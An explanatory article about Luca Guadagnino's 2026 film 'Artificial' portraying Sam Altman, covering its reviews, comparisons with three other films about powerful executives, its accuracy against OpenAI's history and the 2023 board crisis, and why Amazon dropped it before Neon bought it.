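Yorke and The Verge may both be right, since Altman could be frank about his ambition and still lie to colleagues about particular decisions. However, who deserves the blame depends on how much he deceives them. The people around him are mostly victims if he deceives everyone, but they share the responsibility if he tells them that the technology could ruin the world and they help him build it anyway.

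### Charm without sympathy

Even hostile critics felt the character's appeal. TheWrap called him a master of seduction. Artemyeva thought the script left Altman obscure but credited Garfield with making him a convincing person whose love viewers cannot help wanting. The A.V. Club headlined its coverage of the November trailer "Andrew Garfield makes Sam Altman almost charming in full Artificial trailer". The Financial Times found him less appealing and thought he lacked "a certain spooky visionary vibe", though Dellinger suggested that his ordinariness could be deliberate.

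Charm helped make Jesse Eisenberg's Zuckerberg an antihero in *The Social Network*, but Ryan thought it did not do the same for Altman. He wrote that David Fincher came close to revering Zuckerberg, and showed a focused young man hurt by how others looked down on him. That hurt gave the audience a reason to sympathise. Reviewers of *Artificial* describe nothing comparable in Altman. They describe how his charm affects other people, above all Sutskever, so a viewer who enjoys Altman's company is responding to the same charm he uses to do harm. Dellinger found some human understanding in the portrait but, in the end, deep contempt.

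A known weakness of this approach is that viewers may admire the characters it means to criticize. Ryan still has mixed feelings about *The Wolf of Wall Street* because its crooks spend most of the film dancing on yachts, and some of its audience took them for heroes. Guadagnino's slow-motion parties could be misread in the same way. The reviewers at New York and London mostly understood that they were meant to disapprove, but they arrived knowing a good deal about Altman, and a general audience may know less.

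### Is Sutskever the hero?

Reports about the portrayal began long before the premiere. In May, when Amazon still planned to release the film, *Explosive OpenAI film features 'unsympathetic' portrayal of Sam Altman* (Siegel, 2026) reported in Page Six that the real hero was a lesser-known figure.

The reviews partly support this. Castillo wrote that the heart of the film belongs to Sutskever, who is too earnest to lie even when the company's future depends on it. The Hollywood Reporter credited Borisov with an "anchoring humanity" that saves the film from despair. The Daily Beast called Sutskever the true believer, who expects AI to bring enormous benefits and whose hopes Altman knows how to exploit. He also finally stands up to his loudest supporter, as heroes in such stories do.

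But Sutskever helped to create the problem. He leaves Hinton, who urges caution, for two men who promise speed. Yorke compares the decision to a pact with the Devil, and Adams mentions Faust, the scholar of German legend who trades his soul for knowledge. Faust is a tragic figure, and the comparison suits Sutskever better than "hero" does, because he gets what he asked for and then has to face what it may do.

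Guadagnino and Rich therefore treat Sutskever and Altman differently, though both men share the fault of hurrying. Sutskever hurries because the technology seems beautiful to him, and he tries to stop it when he recognises the danger, whereas Altman goes on playing with his phone. Viewers can reasonably find one of them more forgivable because of his motives and conscience, but the machine they built together is no less dangerous for that.

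The contrast also depends on Sutskever being a full character, which Artemyeva denied. She thought the script gave Borisov only one trait to play, intense concentration, first on his invention and later on the catastrophe it might cause. If she is right, Altman looks worse partly because Rich contrasts him with an idea of goodness instead of a person who might have argued back. Castillo saw more in the performance, including an impatience that could break out at any moment.

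### A dangerous technology or a dangerous man

*Artificial* contains several warnings about AI. Hinton worries about safety from the start, and Castillo thought Guadagnino and Rich made a particular effort to show that he has a point. Yorke considers Murati another voice of reason. According to Deadline, Jason Schwartzman's hippie-like character warns about AI developing unchecked.

The warnings come with little technical detail. According to Castillo, the science comes second to the human drama, and Yorke wrote that viewers have to be satisfied with "broad strokes". She compared the film with *The Social Network*, which she considered hardly about Facebook. Gohil (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificialʼ Is a Sharp, Darkly Comic Drama (LFF)*, saw this as a strength and found ambition, fear and the desire for control more compelling than the machines.

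As a result, critics left with different ideas about what to fear. Ryan wrote about a technology that could make everyone obsolete. Magidson's headline mentions doom, and Artemyeva saw the threat as the destruction of humanity. Job loss and human extinction are very different dangers with different evidence, and a film that keeps the threat vague can draw on both fears without having to justify either.

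The story's explanation of the danger also contains a tension. In Yorke's summary, Sutskever's work falls into the "wrong hands", which suggests that AI would be much safer if better people controlled it. Hinton's objection goes further, because if nobody yet knows how to make such a machine safe, even an honest and attentive chief executive could cause a disaster. Yorke also describes OpenAI racing under market pressure, and in a race a careful company may lose to a careless one.

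Someone persuaded by the first explanation would want to replace Altman, while someone persuaded by Hinton, or by the pressure of the race, would want rules that bind every company, whoever runs it. *Artificial* has material for both conclusions, but Altman gets the most memorable scenes, and it is far easier to film him ignoring his staff to play a phone game than to film a competitive market. The main drawback of giving the story a villain is that it may make the danger seem easier to remove than it is, even as it makes the danger vivid.

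### What the makers intended, and what Altman thought

Guadagnino and Rich express much of their judgement through the film's construction, such as telling the story from Sutskever's point of view and giving the good advice to Hinton. Castillo noticed that bright Californian sunlight keeps streaming into the frame, and that Altman has to squint or shield his eyes more than anyone else. She read this as an attempt to throw light on backroom deals. The choice of a comedy writer also matters, because satirists usually exaggerate a real fault so that no one can overlook it.

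Garfield has said that he looked for Altman's traits in himself, including ones he would rather not find. He explained this through Carl Jung's idea of the shadow self, the parts of themselves that people disown. Hiru News quoted him as saying that he had something to come to terms with in the role because he was "so afraid of being it".

Garfield then mentioned Donald Trump and the British politician Nigel Farage, and argued that voters might have kept such men from power if they had recognised the same tendencies in themselves. Deeptonews' *Andrew Garfield Gets Candid on Playing Sam Altman* quotes the insults that followed, including "grifter" and "opportunist". It is unclear whether they apply to Altman alone, since Garfield had just named two politicians. But he was discussing how he prepared to play Altman, and he called these qualities "the bad part of us", so he plainly was not trying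 to defend Altman. He seems to have wanted a villain in whom viewers might recognise something of themselves, which fits the reviews that call the performance human and frightening.

Neon's synopsis is more neutral. It describes a two-decade arms race and a battle over "who should control the tech that could change the fate of humanity". Neon may have left that question open because it has to sell tickets to people with no opinion of Altman.

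Before the premiere, Altman told CNBC that the trailer "looks like an awful movie". He was judging only the trailer and did not dispute any particular scene. His remark was much milder than Musk's reaction to Gibney's documentary. An executive in Altman's position has little to gain from a detailed rebuttal, which would give the film more publicity and invite reporters to check each point.

### Beside the other three films

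| Film | Main harm in the story | Who opposes or questions the executive | How well "villain" fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Social Reckoning* | Extremism and the Capitol riot | Frances Haugen, a former employee | Well, though Zuckerberg is often offscreen |
| *Musk* | Several, from cuts in government to his treatment of his family | Relatives, former partners and critics | In parts |
| *You Can See Everything* | A past fraud and perhaps a new deception | Nathan Fielder, who is also her guest | Poorly |
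| *Artificial* | The neglect of safety in building a powerful technology | Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder | Well, though the worst harm is still a risk |

All four films are about people whom nobody around them can easily stop, and about how those people talk. Zuckerberg rehearses for Congress, Musk insults his critics, Holmes assures Fielder that she is being real, and Altman recruits a scientist with a hug. The film-makers treat public image as part of the executive's power, which helps explain why reviews of the two dramas paid so much attention to the actors' voices and mannerisms.

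*Artificial* is closest to *The Social Reckoning*. Artemyeva, who reviewed *Artificial* as *The Social Reckoning* was opening, thought that anger at careless corporations drove both films and that both neglected their characters, although she found *Artificial* less messy. Each has a sympathetic insider who sees the danger. Haugen, who did not build Facebook's algorithm, can only copy documents and give them to a reporter. Sutskever made the technology he comes to fear, so he has more to feel guilty about, and his seat on the board gives him more power to act.

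The comparison with Holmes is less obvious and more revealing. Both she and Altman raise money on the promise of a technology that other people have to build. Theranos harmed people because its machines did not work, whereas the dread in *Artificial* comes from the possibility that OpenAI's machines, which do work, will keep improving. A court could convict Holmes by testing her claims against the evidence, but nobody can yet test Hinton's fears that way, so Guadagnino has to ask viewers to condemn Altman largely for the risk he is taking.

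Musk, the subject of Gibney's documentary, is a supporting character in *Artificial*. Yorke pairs him with Altman as a threat to Sutskever and Hinton, but most reviewers remembered him as comic relief. The comic portrayal is lenient, because viewers who know Musk only as Barinholtz's buffoon would have little idea of the political influence that Gibney examines.

Guadagnino has also dramatised events that are far from over. Siegler thought it strange to film a story that is "still very much being written in real time". Theranos has closed and the Facebook Files are five years old, but Altman still runs OpenAI, and later events could make the portrait look prophetic or unfair. *Musk* has the same problem, but a documentary about a whole career depends less on how any one part of it turns out.

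The question in Neon's synopsis of who should control the technology is a practical one in *Artificial*, where a board uses its legal power to remove the chief executive and he returns within days. The question lacks this practical side in the other films. Haugen has no vote at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls a majority of the voting shares. Musk's relatives can only describe him, and Holmes no longer has a company by the time Fielder meets her.

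## How accurate is "Artificial" about OpenAI?

Reviewers say *Artificial* follows the main events of OpenAI's history. Its central accusation is that Sam Altman misled the people around him, which former colleagues have supported under oath. The film is less reliable about which people were responsible for what. Luca Guadagnino and Simon Rich appear to show Altman performing a ritual that Ilya Sutskever made famous at OpenAI, and to blame him for choices that other founders shared.

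### Why the board could dismiss him

Altman, Sutskever, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The research soon needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could accept investment. OpenAI capped investors' profits and promised anything above the cap to the non-profit.

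The board of OpenAI's non-profit controlled its for-profit company, and the directors owed their duty to the mission, not to shareholders. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no board seat or vote. Altman held no shares of his own, so he could not outvote the directors as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta.

OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of the directors to remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting, if they agreed in writing. Three of the nine directors left during 2023. The remaining six were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. The departures gave Sutskever and the three outsiders a majority, which four directors would not have had on the nine-member board.

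The directors could dismiss Altman as chief executive, but they could not make his staff stay or force Microsoft to keep supplying money and computers. OpenAI was also preparing to let employees sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale at risk, so employees had financial as well as personal reasons to want him back.

### Five days in November 2023

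| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | Around noon in San Francisco, the four directors dismiss Altman on a video call. They announce that he was not "consistently candid in his communications" and make Mira Murati interim chief executive. Brockman loses the chairmanship and resigns, and three senior researchers follow him. |
| Saturday 18 November | Investors press for Altman's return. The board agrees in principle to resign and take him back, but misses the deadline for doing so. |
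| Sunday 19 November | Altman and Brockman negotiate at OpenAI's offices, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The board instead replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. |
| Monday 20 November | Microsoft says it will hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research team. In a letter, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threaten to leave unless the board resigns. Sutskever signs it and apologises in public. |
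| Tuesday 21 November | OpenAI announces a deal for Altman's return. The new board consists of Bret Taylor, a former joint head of the software company Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. |

The directors gave no example of anything Altman had concealed. An internal memo the next day ruled out "malfeasance", which left employees even less sure why the board had removed him. The board therefore expected them to accept the loss of a popular leader with only one vague phrase as an explanation.

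Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat credible. According to their letter, Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for all OpenAI employees who wanted to move. If they had gone, the board would have kept legal control of an organisation with almost no staff, while Altman continued the same work at a much larger company with no duty to OpenAI's mission.

Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and had never meant to harm OpenAI, but he did not withdraw his complaints about Altman. He may still have believed that Altman deserved to go, and regretted the dismissal because it nearly destroyed the company.

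Altman did not get everything he wanted. He and Brockman returned without their seats on the board, and he agreed to an investigation of his conduct. But Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats too, so three of the four people who had dismissed him no longer had any say over him.

### Was Altman honest with his colleagues?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI said WilmerHale had concluded that the old board was entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board the same day.

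According to OpenAI's summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The summary is the best evidence against any suggestion in *Artificial* that the directors acted because Altman was about to release something dangerous. It does not rule out dishonesty on his part, since lying can break down trust.

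The public also cannot check the lawyers' reasoning. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that WilmerHale had produced no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings on the details, but a person involved disputed his account.

In May 2024, Toner said that the board had not known in advance about the release of ChatGPT, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman and supplied screenshots as evidence of his lying and manipulation.

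OpenAI rejected much of this. Taylor pointed to WilmerHale's conclusion that safety was not the reason for Altman's dismissal. The company said that Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and that he gained nothing from it. That addresses the suspicion that he was enriching himself, but not Toner's complaint that the directors should have been told about it.

Altman's credibility suffered again that month over agreements OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign. The company could cancel the shares of people who refused to promise not to criticise it. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision, but the news site Vox then published company documents with similar terms and his signature. He may not have read every clause, but as chief executive he was responsible for what he signed.

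The fullest evidence came from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in California in the spring of 2026. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and by then owned a competing AI business. He argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he had given about $38 million, and his lawyers made Altman's honesty a main theme of their closing argument.

Sutskever's evidence was the most damaging. Before Altman's dismissal, he compiled a dossier for the outside directors. The New Yorker described it as about 70 pages of messages, documents and photographs. In it, he alleged that Altman showed a consistent pattern of lying to executives and the board, particularly about safety. Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had thought dismissal was the right response. He also admitted that much of the material came from Murati and that he had not checked some of the incidents with the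 people involved.

In recorded testimony, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by the company's internal safety board. She said that when she checked with the company's senior lawyer, his account did not match Altman's. This is stronger evidence than a general complaint about Altman's character because it concerns a particular statement that she checked at the time. It also connects the charge of dishonesty with the neglect of safety, as *Artificial* does.

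Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy. His defenders can point out that his accusers are not neutral. Sutskever had lost some of his responsibilities in October 2023, Toner had lost her seat on the board, and both Sutskever and Murati now run rival AI companies. Murati also worked to bring Altman back during the crisis, which is hard to reconcile with believing he was unfit to lead. She said she did so because OpenAI might otherwise have collapsed.

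In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. So OpenAI won the case without a ruling on whether Altman had told the truth.

Overall, the evidence supports the claim that Altman misled senior colleagues and directors on several occasions. It does not establish the more extreme character whom The Verge, in the passage quoted by Pandey, described as someone who will use "anyone, anytime, anywhere" to get his way. A few disputed conversations at work cannot prove a judgement about his whole personality.

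### The film beside the record

According to the headline of The Verge's review, *Artificial* sticks to the facts. But a film can get events and their order right and still invent what people said and did. Until 25 December, most people can know its scenes only through trailers and festival reviews, which sometimes disagree. For example, Yorke places Sutskever's first meeting with Geoffrey Hinton in a classroom, while Adams places it in an office.

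Andrew Garfield told Esquire's British edition that he had never met Altman, Hiru News reported. He said he had worked from the script, court transcripts, interviews and research, and added that "we were telling a story". Those transcripts cannot have come from the 2026 trial, because filming finished in October 2025. Trial testimony that matches the film is therefore fairly independent support for what Rich wrote.

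#### Sutskever and Hinton

Sutskever's first meeting with Hinton did happen, but Rich has compressed and embellished it. Hinton has said in interviews that Sutskever knocked on his door as a student and explained that he would rather work in the laboratory than keep cooking chips. Hinton gave him a research paper to read. About a week later, Sutskever came back with an objection that took researchers years to work through.

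The film shortens the week to a few moments. Adams also describes Sutskever wiping Hinton's calculations off the blackboard to make room for his own. Hinton's story doesn't include this detail, and it was probably invented. The scene is still fair to both men, since the real Sutskever did impress Hinton by questioning something experts took for granted.

The sale to Google is also real, but Yorke's description differs from the record in two ways. She gives the price as $20 million, but Google paid $44 million. She also writes of a "duo", but Hinton and Sutskever had a third partner, Alex Krizhevsky, who gave his name to AlexNet, the three researchers' most famous system. These simplifications may be Yorke's and not Rich's. If the film does omit Krizhevsky, the story is more neatly about a teacher and his favourite student.

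Rich follows the real dates more closely in the next part of the story. Sutskever did leave Google to help found OpenAI at the end of 2015. In Yorke's summary, Dario Amodei, who later founded the rival company Anthropic, arrives from Google some months after that, as he did in 2016.

#### Who led the chant?

The change that matters most to the film's argument is who leads the chant "Feel the AGI!" In Adams's account, Altman does. OpenAI employees did chant it, but The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that Sutskever had led them, at the company's 2022 holiday party. He had also burned a wooden effigy at a staff retreat, representing an AI whose aims conflicted with humanity's.

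Giving the chant to Altman makes him the cult's only leader, but Sutskever did as much as anyone to give OpenAI its quasi-religious atmosphere. The effigy also suggests that Sutskever's excitement about AGI and his fear of it went together. A more accurate scene would have made him a stranger and more interesting character, but weakened the contrast between the innocent scientist and the manipulative businessman.

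Sutskever also doubted Altman early on. In September 2017, after working with Altman for less than two years, Sutskever and Brockman sent him and Musk an email, later released through the lawsuit, asking why Altman wanted so badly to be chief executive and whether AGI was really his main motivation. Sutskever stayed at OpenAI for more than six years after that, so it is hard to see him simply as a man Altman deceived.

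#### Did Altman abandon the founding ideals?

According to The A.V. Club, the film portrays Altman as sacrificing OpenAI's ideals to growth, but that charge is open to dispute. Emails from the lawsuit show that by 2017 Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were all discussing a for-profit company, because they expected to need far more money for computers. Musk wanted control of it, and the others resisted.

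Sutskever had also begun to move away from openness, one of the founding ideals. Early in 2016 he wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, and that it would be fine not to share the science. Secrecy might have been the safer choice, but Altman did not impose it on Sutskever against his will.

Altman is more clearly responsible for what came later. He became chief executive in 2019, secured Microsoft's investment and ran the company when it released ChatGPT. In 2023 he also sought billions of dollars from Middle Eastern investors for an AI chip business, which Sutskever and his allies opposed as a misuse of OpenAI's name. The film's account of the years just before the crisis is therefore better supported than its account of OpenAI's origins.

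#### Candy Crush and the safety team

The only source for the Candy Crush scene is the final trailer. The scene is almost certainly an invented joke about a complaint that former employees have made seriously. Strange concluded from the trailer that the film's two main subjects were Altman's alleged recklessness about safety and his loose relationship with the truth.

Jan Leike led the OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. He made the best-known complaint when he resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of its computing power, but Fortune reported that the team never received it.

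Altman's reply was very different from his behaviour in the trailer. He thanked Leike, agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. His critics could answer that his agreement meant little when the computing power had gone to other work. Still, an executive who listens politely but gives safety too few resources is a different problem from one who does not listen, and is harder for colleagues to recognise.

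#### Weapons, bunkers and the end of the world

The film's publicity departs most from the factual record. The A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield plots the fall of countries in the Artificial teaser* describes Altman walking through corridors lined with automatic weapons as he promises that "countries will fall" and industries will collapse. Adams's review also mentions a bunker.

Guadagnino and Rich based these details on fact but exaggerated them. Altman's private preparations for a disaster are unusual, but they fall far short of an armoury. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that he had guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, as well as land in Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to. In 2025 he said he owned reinforced basements but nothing he would call a bunker.

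The speech about collapse also resembles something Altman said in 2015, months before OpenAI was founded. He told an audience that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He was at least half joking. The teaser presents the joke as a plan, which makes Altman seem to want a danger that he found darkly funny.

Albergotti (2026) made a related objection in *Trailer for Altman biopic misses the real drama*, on the news site Semafor. He thought the real events were more interesting than OpenAI's story retold as a Bond film without James Bond. But he had seen only a trailer, and the reviews describe a film with much more conversation and office politics than the corridor of guns suggests.

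#### The man who cannot lie

The real Sutskever could keep a secret, though the film's version may be too earnest to lie. He sent his dossier to the outside directors in a form that disappeared after they read it, because he feared Altman would find a way to stop them if he learned of their discussions. Altman learned of his dismissal only minutes beforehand, on a call Sutskever had arranged.

This makes Sutskever a capable plotter as well as an idealist. It doesn't make him a liar, and he had a reason for secrecy if he was right about Altman. Dellinger reported that the film covers the dismissal, so Guadagnino had a chance to show both sides of Sutskever, but the festival reviewers focus on his innocence.

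The film's sceptical Murati has a basis in fact, since the real Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman. She then accepted his job, tried within two days to rehire him, and testified in 2026 that he had misled her. Of everyone involved, she best illustrates Albergotti's point that the real story was more interesting than a contest between a villain and his victims.

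## Why did Amazon drop "Artificial", and were the other films at risk?

Amazon's film studio, Amazon MGM, paid for *Artificial* but announced on 19 June 2026, when the film was nearly finished, that it would not release it. Less than four months earlier, Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. That conflict of interest probably influenced the decision, although no document or named witness has confirmed this, and Amazon denies that the film's subject was a factor. *Musk* faced legal threats from its subject and reports that one of its distributors might withdraw.

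### From Amazon to Neon

The Page Six article of 4 May that described an unsympathetic Altman also reported Amazon's plans for the film. Siegel wrote that the studio was aiming to release it in early 2027 to avoid competing with *The Social Reckoning*, another film about cutthroat technology billionaires. Test screenings were almost over, and the studio was about to finalize the edit. Siegel noted the awkward fact that Altman was a friend of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, but gave no hint that Amazon might pull out.

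Amazon dropped *Artificial* less than seven weeks later, after spending about $40 million on it. TheWrap, a Hollywood trade site, reported that the studio had been considering a premiere at the SXSW festival in Texas the following spring. Potential buyers at other studios saw the film the day before the announcement, according to a Variety report that Siegler quotes in *Amazon Meddles*.

By 21 June, Netflix, A24 and Universal's Focus Features had turned down "Artificial". The Express Tribune's *Mubi emerges as front-runner for Luca Guadagnino’s 'Artificial'* (2026) relayed this from Variety and named Mubi, a streaming service that also distributes films, as the most likely buyer. Mubi had previously picked up the horror film *The Substance* after Universal dropped it, and the film earned $77.3 million and an Oscar nomination for best picture.

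On 30 June, Neon (2026) announced that it had bought the worldwide rights to *Artificial* from Amazon MGM and would enter the film in that year's Oscar race. Neon had already won best picture with *Parasite* and *Anora*. Its autumn calendar was crowded, and TheWrap's *Neon Plots Awards Push for Luca Guadagnino’s Sam Altman Movie ‘Artificial’* suggested that Neon might release the film on Christmas Day, a date it had promised to Chloe Domont's *A Place in Hell*. Neon did choose that date for *Artificial*.

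Reports disagree about what Neon paid. Coyle (2026), in *OpenAI film 'Artificial,' dropped by Amazon, finds a new home with Neon*, reported for the Associated Press that there had been a bidding process and that Neon would not disclose the price. Dark Horizons' *NEON Acquires Guadagnino's AI-Themed "Artificial"* put the offer at more than $20 million, the highest in Neon's history, and said that Mubi had lowered its bid once other companies dropped out. But Film Stories' *Neon didn't have to pay a penny for the OpenAI drama* relayed a report that Neon got the film for nothing. Both could be partly right if Neon promised to spend the money on marketing instead of paying Amazon. Either way, Amazon probably made a large loss, unless it kept a share of the film's earnings.

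The sale also moved the film's opening forward. Amazon had planned to release *Artificial* in 2027, too late for it to be among the autumn 2026 films that journalists wrote about as a wave.

### Days or months after the OpenAI deal?

OpenAI (2026) announced Amazon's $50 billion investment on 27 February, exactly 16 weeks before Amazon dropped "Artificial", and Amazon published a matching release. Some accounts make the timing look more incriminating than it was. The News International's *Lucas Guadagnino breaks silence on Amazon axing his AI movie* (2026) wrongly placed the withdrawal "just a few days" after Amazon signed the deal.

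The payment schedule may have caused some of the confusion. Amazon was to invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". The relationship was still new in June, and much of the money may have been unpaid.

Amazon was OpenAI's supplier as well as its investor, so offending OpenAI would also have put revenue at risk. OpenAI agreed to expand an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years. That business became the only outside cloud provider to sell Frontier, OpenAI's system for running teams of AI agents inside companies.

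The correct date weakens the simplest suspicion, that Amazon signed the deal and immediately dropped *Artificial*. The studio kept working on the film for months afterwards and in early May still planned to release it. Anyone who blames the deal has to explain what changed between early May and 19 June.

### Amazon's reasons

Amazon may have dropped *Artificial* because the film was darker than expected. A source familiar with Amazon's thinking told Matthew Belloni, who broke the story for the newsletter company Puck, that it had turned out markedly darker than Simon Rich's script and Guadagnino's pitch. Mike Hopkins, the head of Prime Video and Amazon MGM, decided to drop it after seeing a cut.

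This account has some support, since Siegel had already reported that the script changed significantly once Guadagnino began work on it. But Amazon can't have been completely surprised. According to Variety, it had seen all the early versions of the script, and Siegler wrote that its executives watched cuts of the film as it progressed. They also knew that the story was about a board dismissing Altman, which was unlikely to flatter him.

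Amazon publicly contradicted Puck's source. The studio denied that the film's subject or tone had influenced its decision, and said only that *Artificial* would "be better served if it were released by a different studio". That explains almost nothing, because it could be true whether Amazon disliked the film, feared for its partnership with OpenAI or expected every interview with Andrew Garfield to turn into questions about the investment.

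The evidence for a conflict of interest is circumstantial but strong. TheWrap's *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic* pointed out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly within the year, and that bad publicity beforehand could cost Amazon money. When Amazon approved the film, its main AI investment was in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. OpenAI became a major business partner only after filming had finished.

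Siegler compared the film's cost, which he estimated at around $50 million, with the $50 billion deal. He added that money was not the only consideration, because dropping a finished film could damage Amazon's reputation with directors and stars. The size of the deal gave Amazon a motive, but it is not evidence that Hopkins acted on it or that anyone at OpenAI complained. Altman had attended Bezos's wedding the year before, but no evidence has emerged that he asked his friend for a favour. OpenAI did not respond to TheWrap's request for comment.

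Amazon also had commercial reasons to doubt the film. Amazon MGM had a hit in 2026 with *Project Hail Mary*, but *Mercy*, *Crime 101* and *Masters of the Universe* all failed to earn back their budgets. A top agent who had read the script of *Artificial* told TheWrap that it was "a big 'who cares' slog". World of Reel, a film blog, reported mixed reactions from potential buyers. One executive's staff were so unimpressed that the company never considered the film, another person called it excellent, and a third had heard that it had a very slow first hour but a strong second. Marketing a film can cost as much as making it, so a studio may sensibly stop spending on one that is already finished.

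However, doubts about ticket sales don't explain why Amazon gave up *Artificial* altogether. Variety reported that test audiences had responded very positively, and Amazon had once regarded the film as a possible Oscar contender. When Apple lost confidence in the box-office prospects of *Wolfs*, a 2024 comedy with George Clooney and Brad Pitt, it cut back the cinema release and showed the film on Apple TV+. Amazon could have done the same on its own streaming service, Prime Video, at little extra cost. Even the agent who disliked the script thought it "undoubtable" that the OpenAI investment had influenced the decision.

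Legal risk is the explanation with the least support. Amazon did not mention it, and neither did the insiders whom Puck and Variety quoted. Under American libel law, a public figure such as Altman has to prove that the film-makers knew a damaging claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. Neon, a much smaller company, then took on the worldwide rights within two weeks, which would have been a strange risk to take if Amazon's lawyers had found a serious problem. Siegler wondered whether Altman feared that the film would lead to threats against him or his family, but this was only a guess.

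The most plausible explanation is that Amazon dropped "Artificial" because of both the film's darker tone and the company's deal with Altman. Amazon had been willing to sell a harsh portrait of him until he became its partner. Once the film was finished, Hopkins may have had to face a conflict that his studio had managed to ignore during editing.

Even so, Amazon helped to find a buyer for *Artificial* rather than trying to suppress it, and the row gave the film a great deal of publicity. By July, Esquire Singapore's *Why a Movie About OpenAI’s Sam Altman Terrified Hollywood* (2026) had described it as briefly the most notorious unreleased film in town. If Amazon wanted to protect Altman's reputation, it chose a poor method, but the sale did let it avoid releasing an attack on a partner under its own name.

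Guadagnino was careful in public while the sale was under way. TheWrap's *Luca Guadagnino Speaks Out on ‘Artificial’ Fallout* reported his interview with an Italian news programme on 26 June, in which he spoke of "industrial-political issues" and recalled *The Reagans*. The US network CBS dropped that drama about Ronald and Nancy Reagan in 2003 after pressure from Republicans, and a smaller channel showed it instead. He was right to expect a similar ending for *Artificial*. The causes are harder to compare, because Republicans attacked *The Reagans* openly, but nobody has produced evidence of a campaign against Guadagnino's film.

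### The threats over "Musk"

Elon Musk's lawyers threatened legal action over *Musk*, Alex Gibney's documentary about him, and in September reports spread that Universal might not release it. Universal was handling the film outside the United States, while Bleecker Street, a small independent distributor, had the American cinema release. Universal denied that it was withdrawing. Siegler called the rumours "seemingly unfounded" but said the studio might have backtracked, so Universal may have hesitated.

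If Universal had left, *Musk* would still have reached American cinemas, but its international release would have suffered, and the legal risk was also greater abroad. In the United States, Elon Musk would face the same high standard of proof as Altman. In England, a libel defendant who relies on the truth of a statement has to prove it, even when the person suing is famous. That would be difficult for the film's distributor, because relatives and former partners describe private events in it.

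A lawsuit by Musk could do harm even if he lost. His social network, X, sued the campaign group Media Matters in 2023 over a report about advertisements appearing beside extremist posts, and the group laid off staff the following year as it fought several legal battles. A documentary of nearly four hours is unlikely to make much money, and defending it could easily cost more than the profit. Siegler listed other reasons for a distributor to be nervous, including Musk's political connections and his control of X.

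The remaining two films seem to have faced fewer obstacles. In June an article in TheWrap raised the possibility that Meta would find a way to interfere with *The Social Reckoning*, but Sony opened it on 9 October, the date it had announced by early May. Sony makes films and electronics and had no deal with Meta comparable to Amazon's with OpenAI. Elizabeth Holmes had no company or fortune with which to threaten A24. Nathan Fielder and Lance Oppenheim had also made *You Can See Everything* in secret, which left little chance for anyone to object beforehand.

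### Studios with a stake in AI

Amazon's conflict was unusually large, but several other film companies have financial ties to the AI industry.

| Company | Tie to an AI company | Part in the story of the four films |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon MGM | Its parent agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and is a major investor in Anthropic | Paid for *Artificial*, then sold it |
| A24 | A $75 million deal with Google DeepMind; one of its backers also invests in OpenAI | Released *You Can See Everything*; declined *Artificial* |
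| Mubi | Its backer Sequoia Capital also invests in OpenAI | Bid for *Artificial* |
| Paramount | Its chief executive's father, Larry Ellison, co-founded Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing power | Declined the script of *Artificial*, according to Puck; Siegel's sources deny that anyone offered it |
| Disney | A $1 billion agreement with OpenAI, since collapsed | None |

A distributor with ties like these may still have refused *Artificial* for other reasons. ComingSoon's *Netflix, A24 Pass on Andrew Garfield’s Sam Altman Movie After Amazon* drew attention to Josh Kushner, an A24 backer whose firm, Thrive Capital, is among OpenAI's largest investors. He would have had a reason to dislike the film, but there is no sign that A24 consulted him, and distributors turn down most of the films they see. Mubi bid for the film despite its own link to OpenAI through Sequoia.

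The risk also depends on which AI company a studio is tied to. A24's deal with Google DeepMind gives it no obvious reason to shield Altman, since Google competes with OpenAI. A drama about Google would create a more direct conflict for A24.

Hollywood's financial interests in AI companies can change quickly. In December 2025 Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to let users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, make clips with Disney characters. The agreement collapsed the following spring when OpenAI decided to close Sora. Nor do all of Hollywood's financial interests favour gentle treatment of the AI industry. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in 2025 for copying their characters.

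Mergers may matter more than any single investment, because they leave a director whose film offends one studio with fewer others to approach. In June Paramount was completing its takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, and TheWrap reported that many people in Hollywood were suspicious of its growing power.

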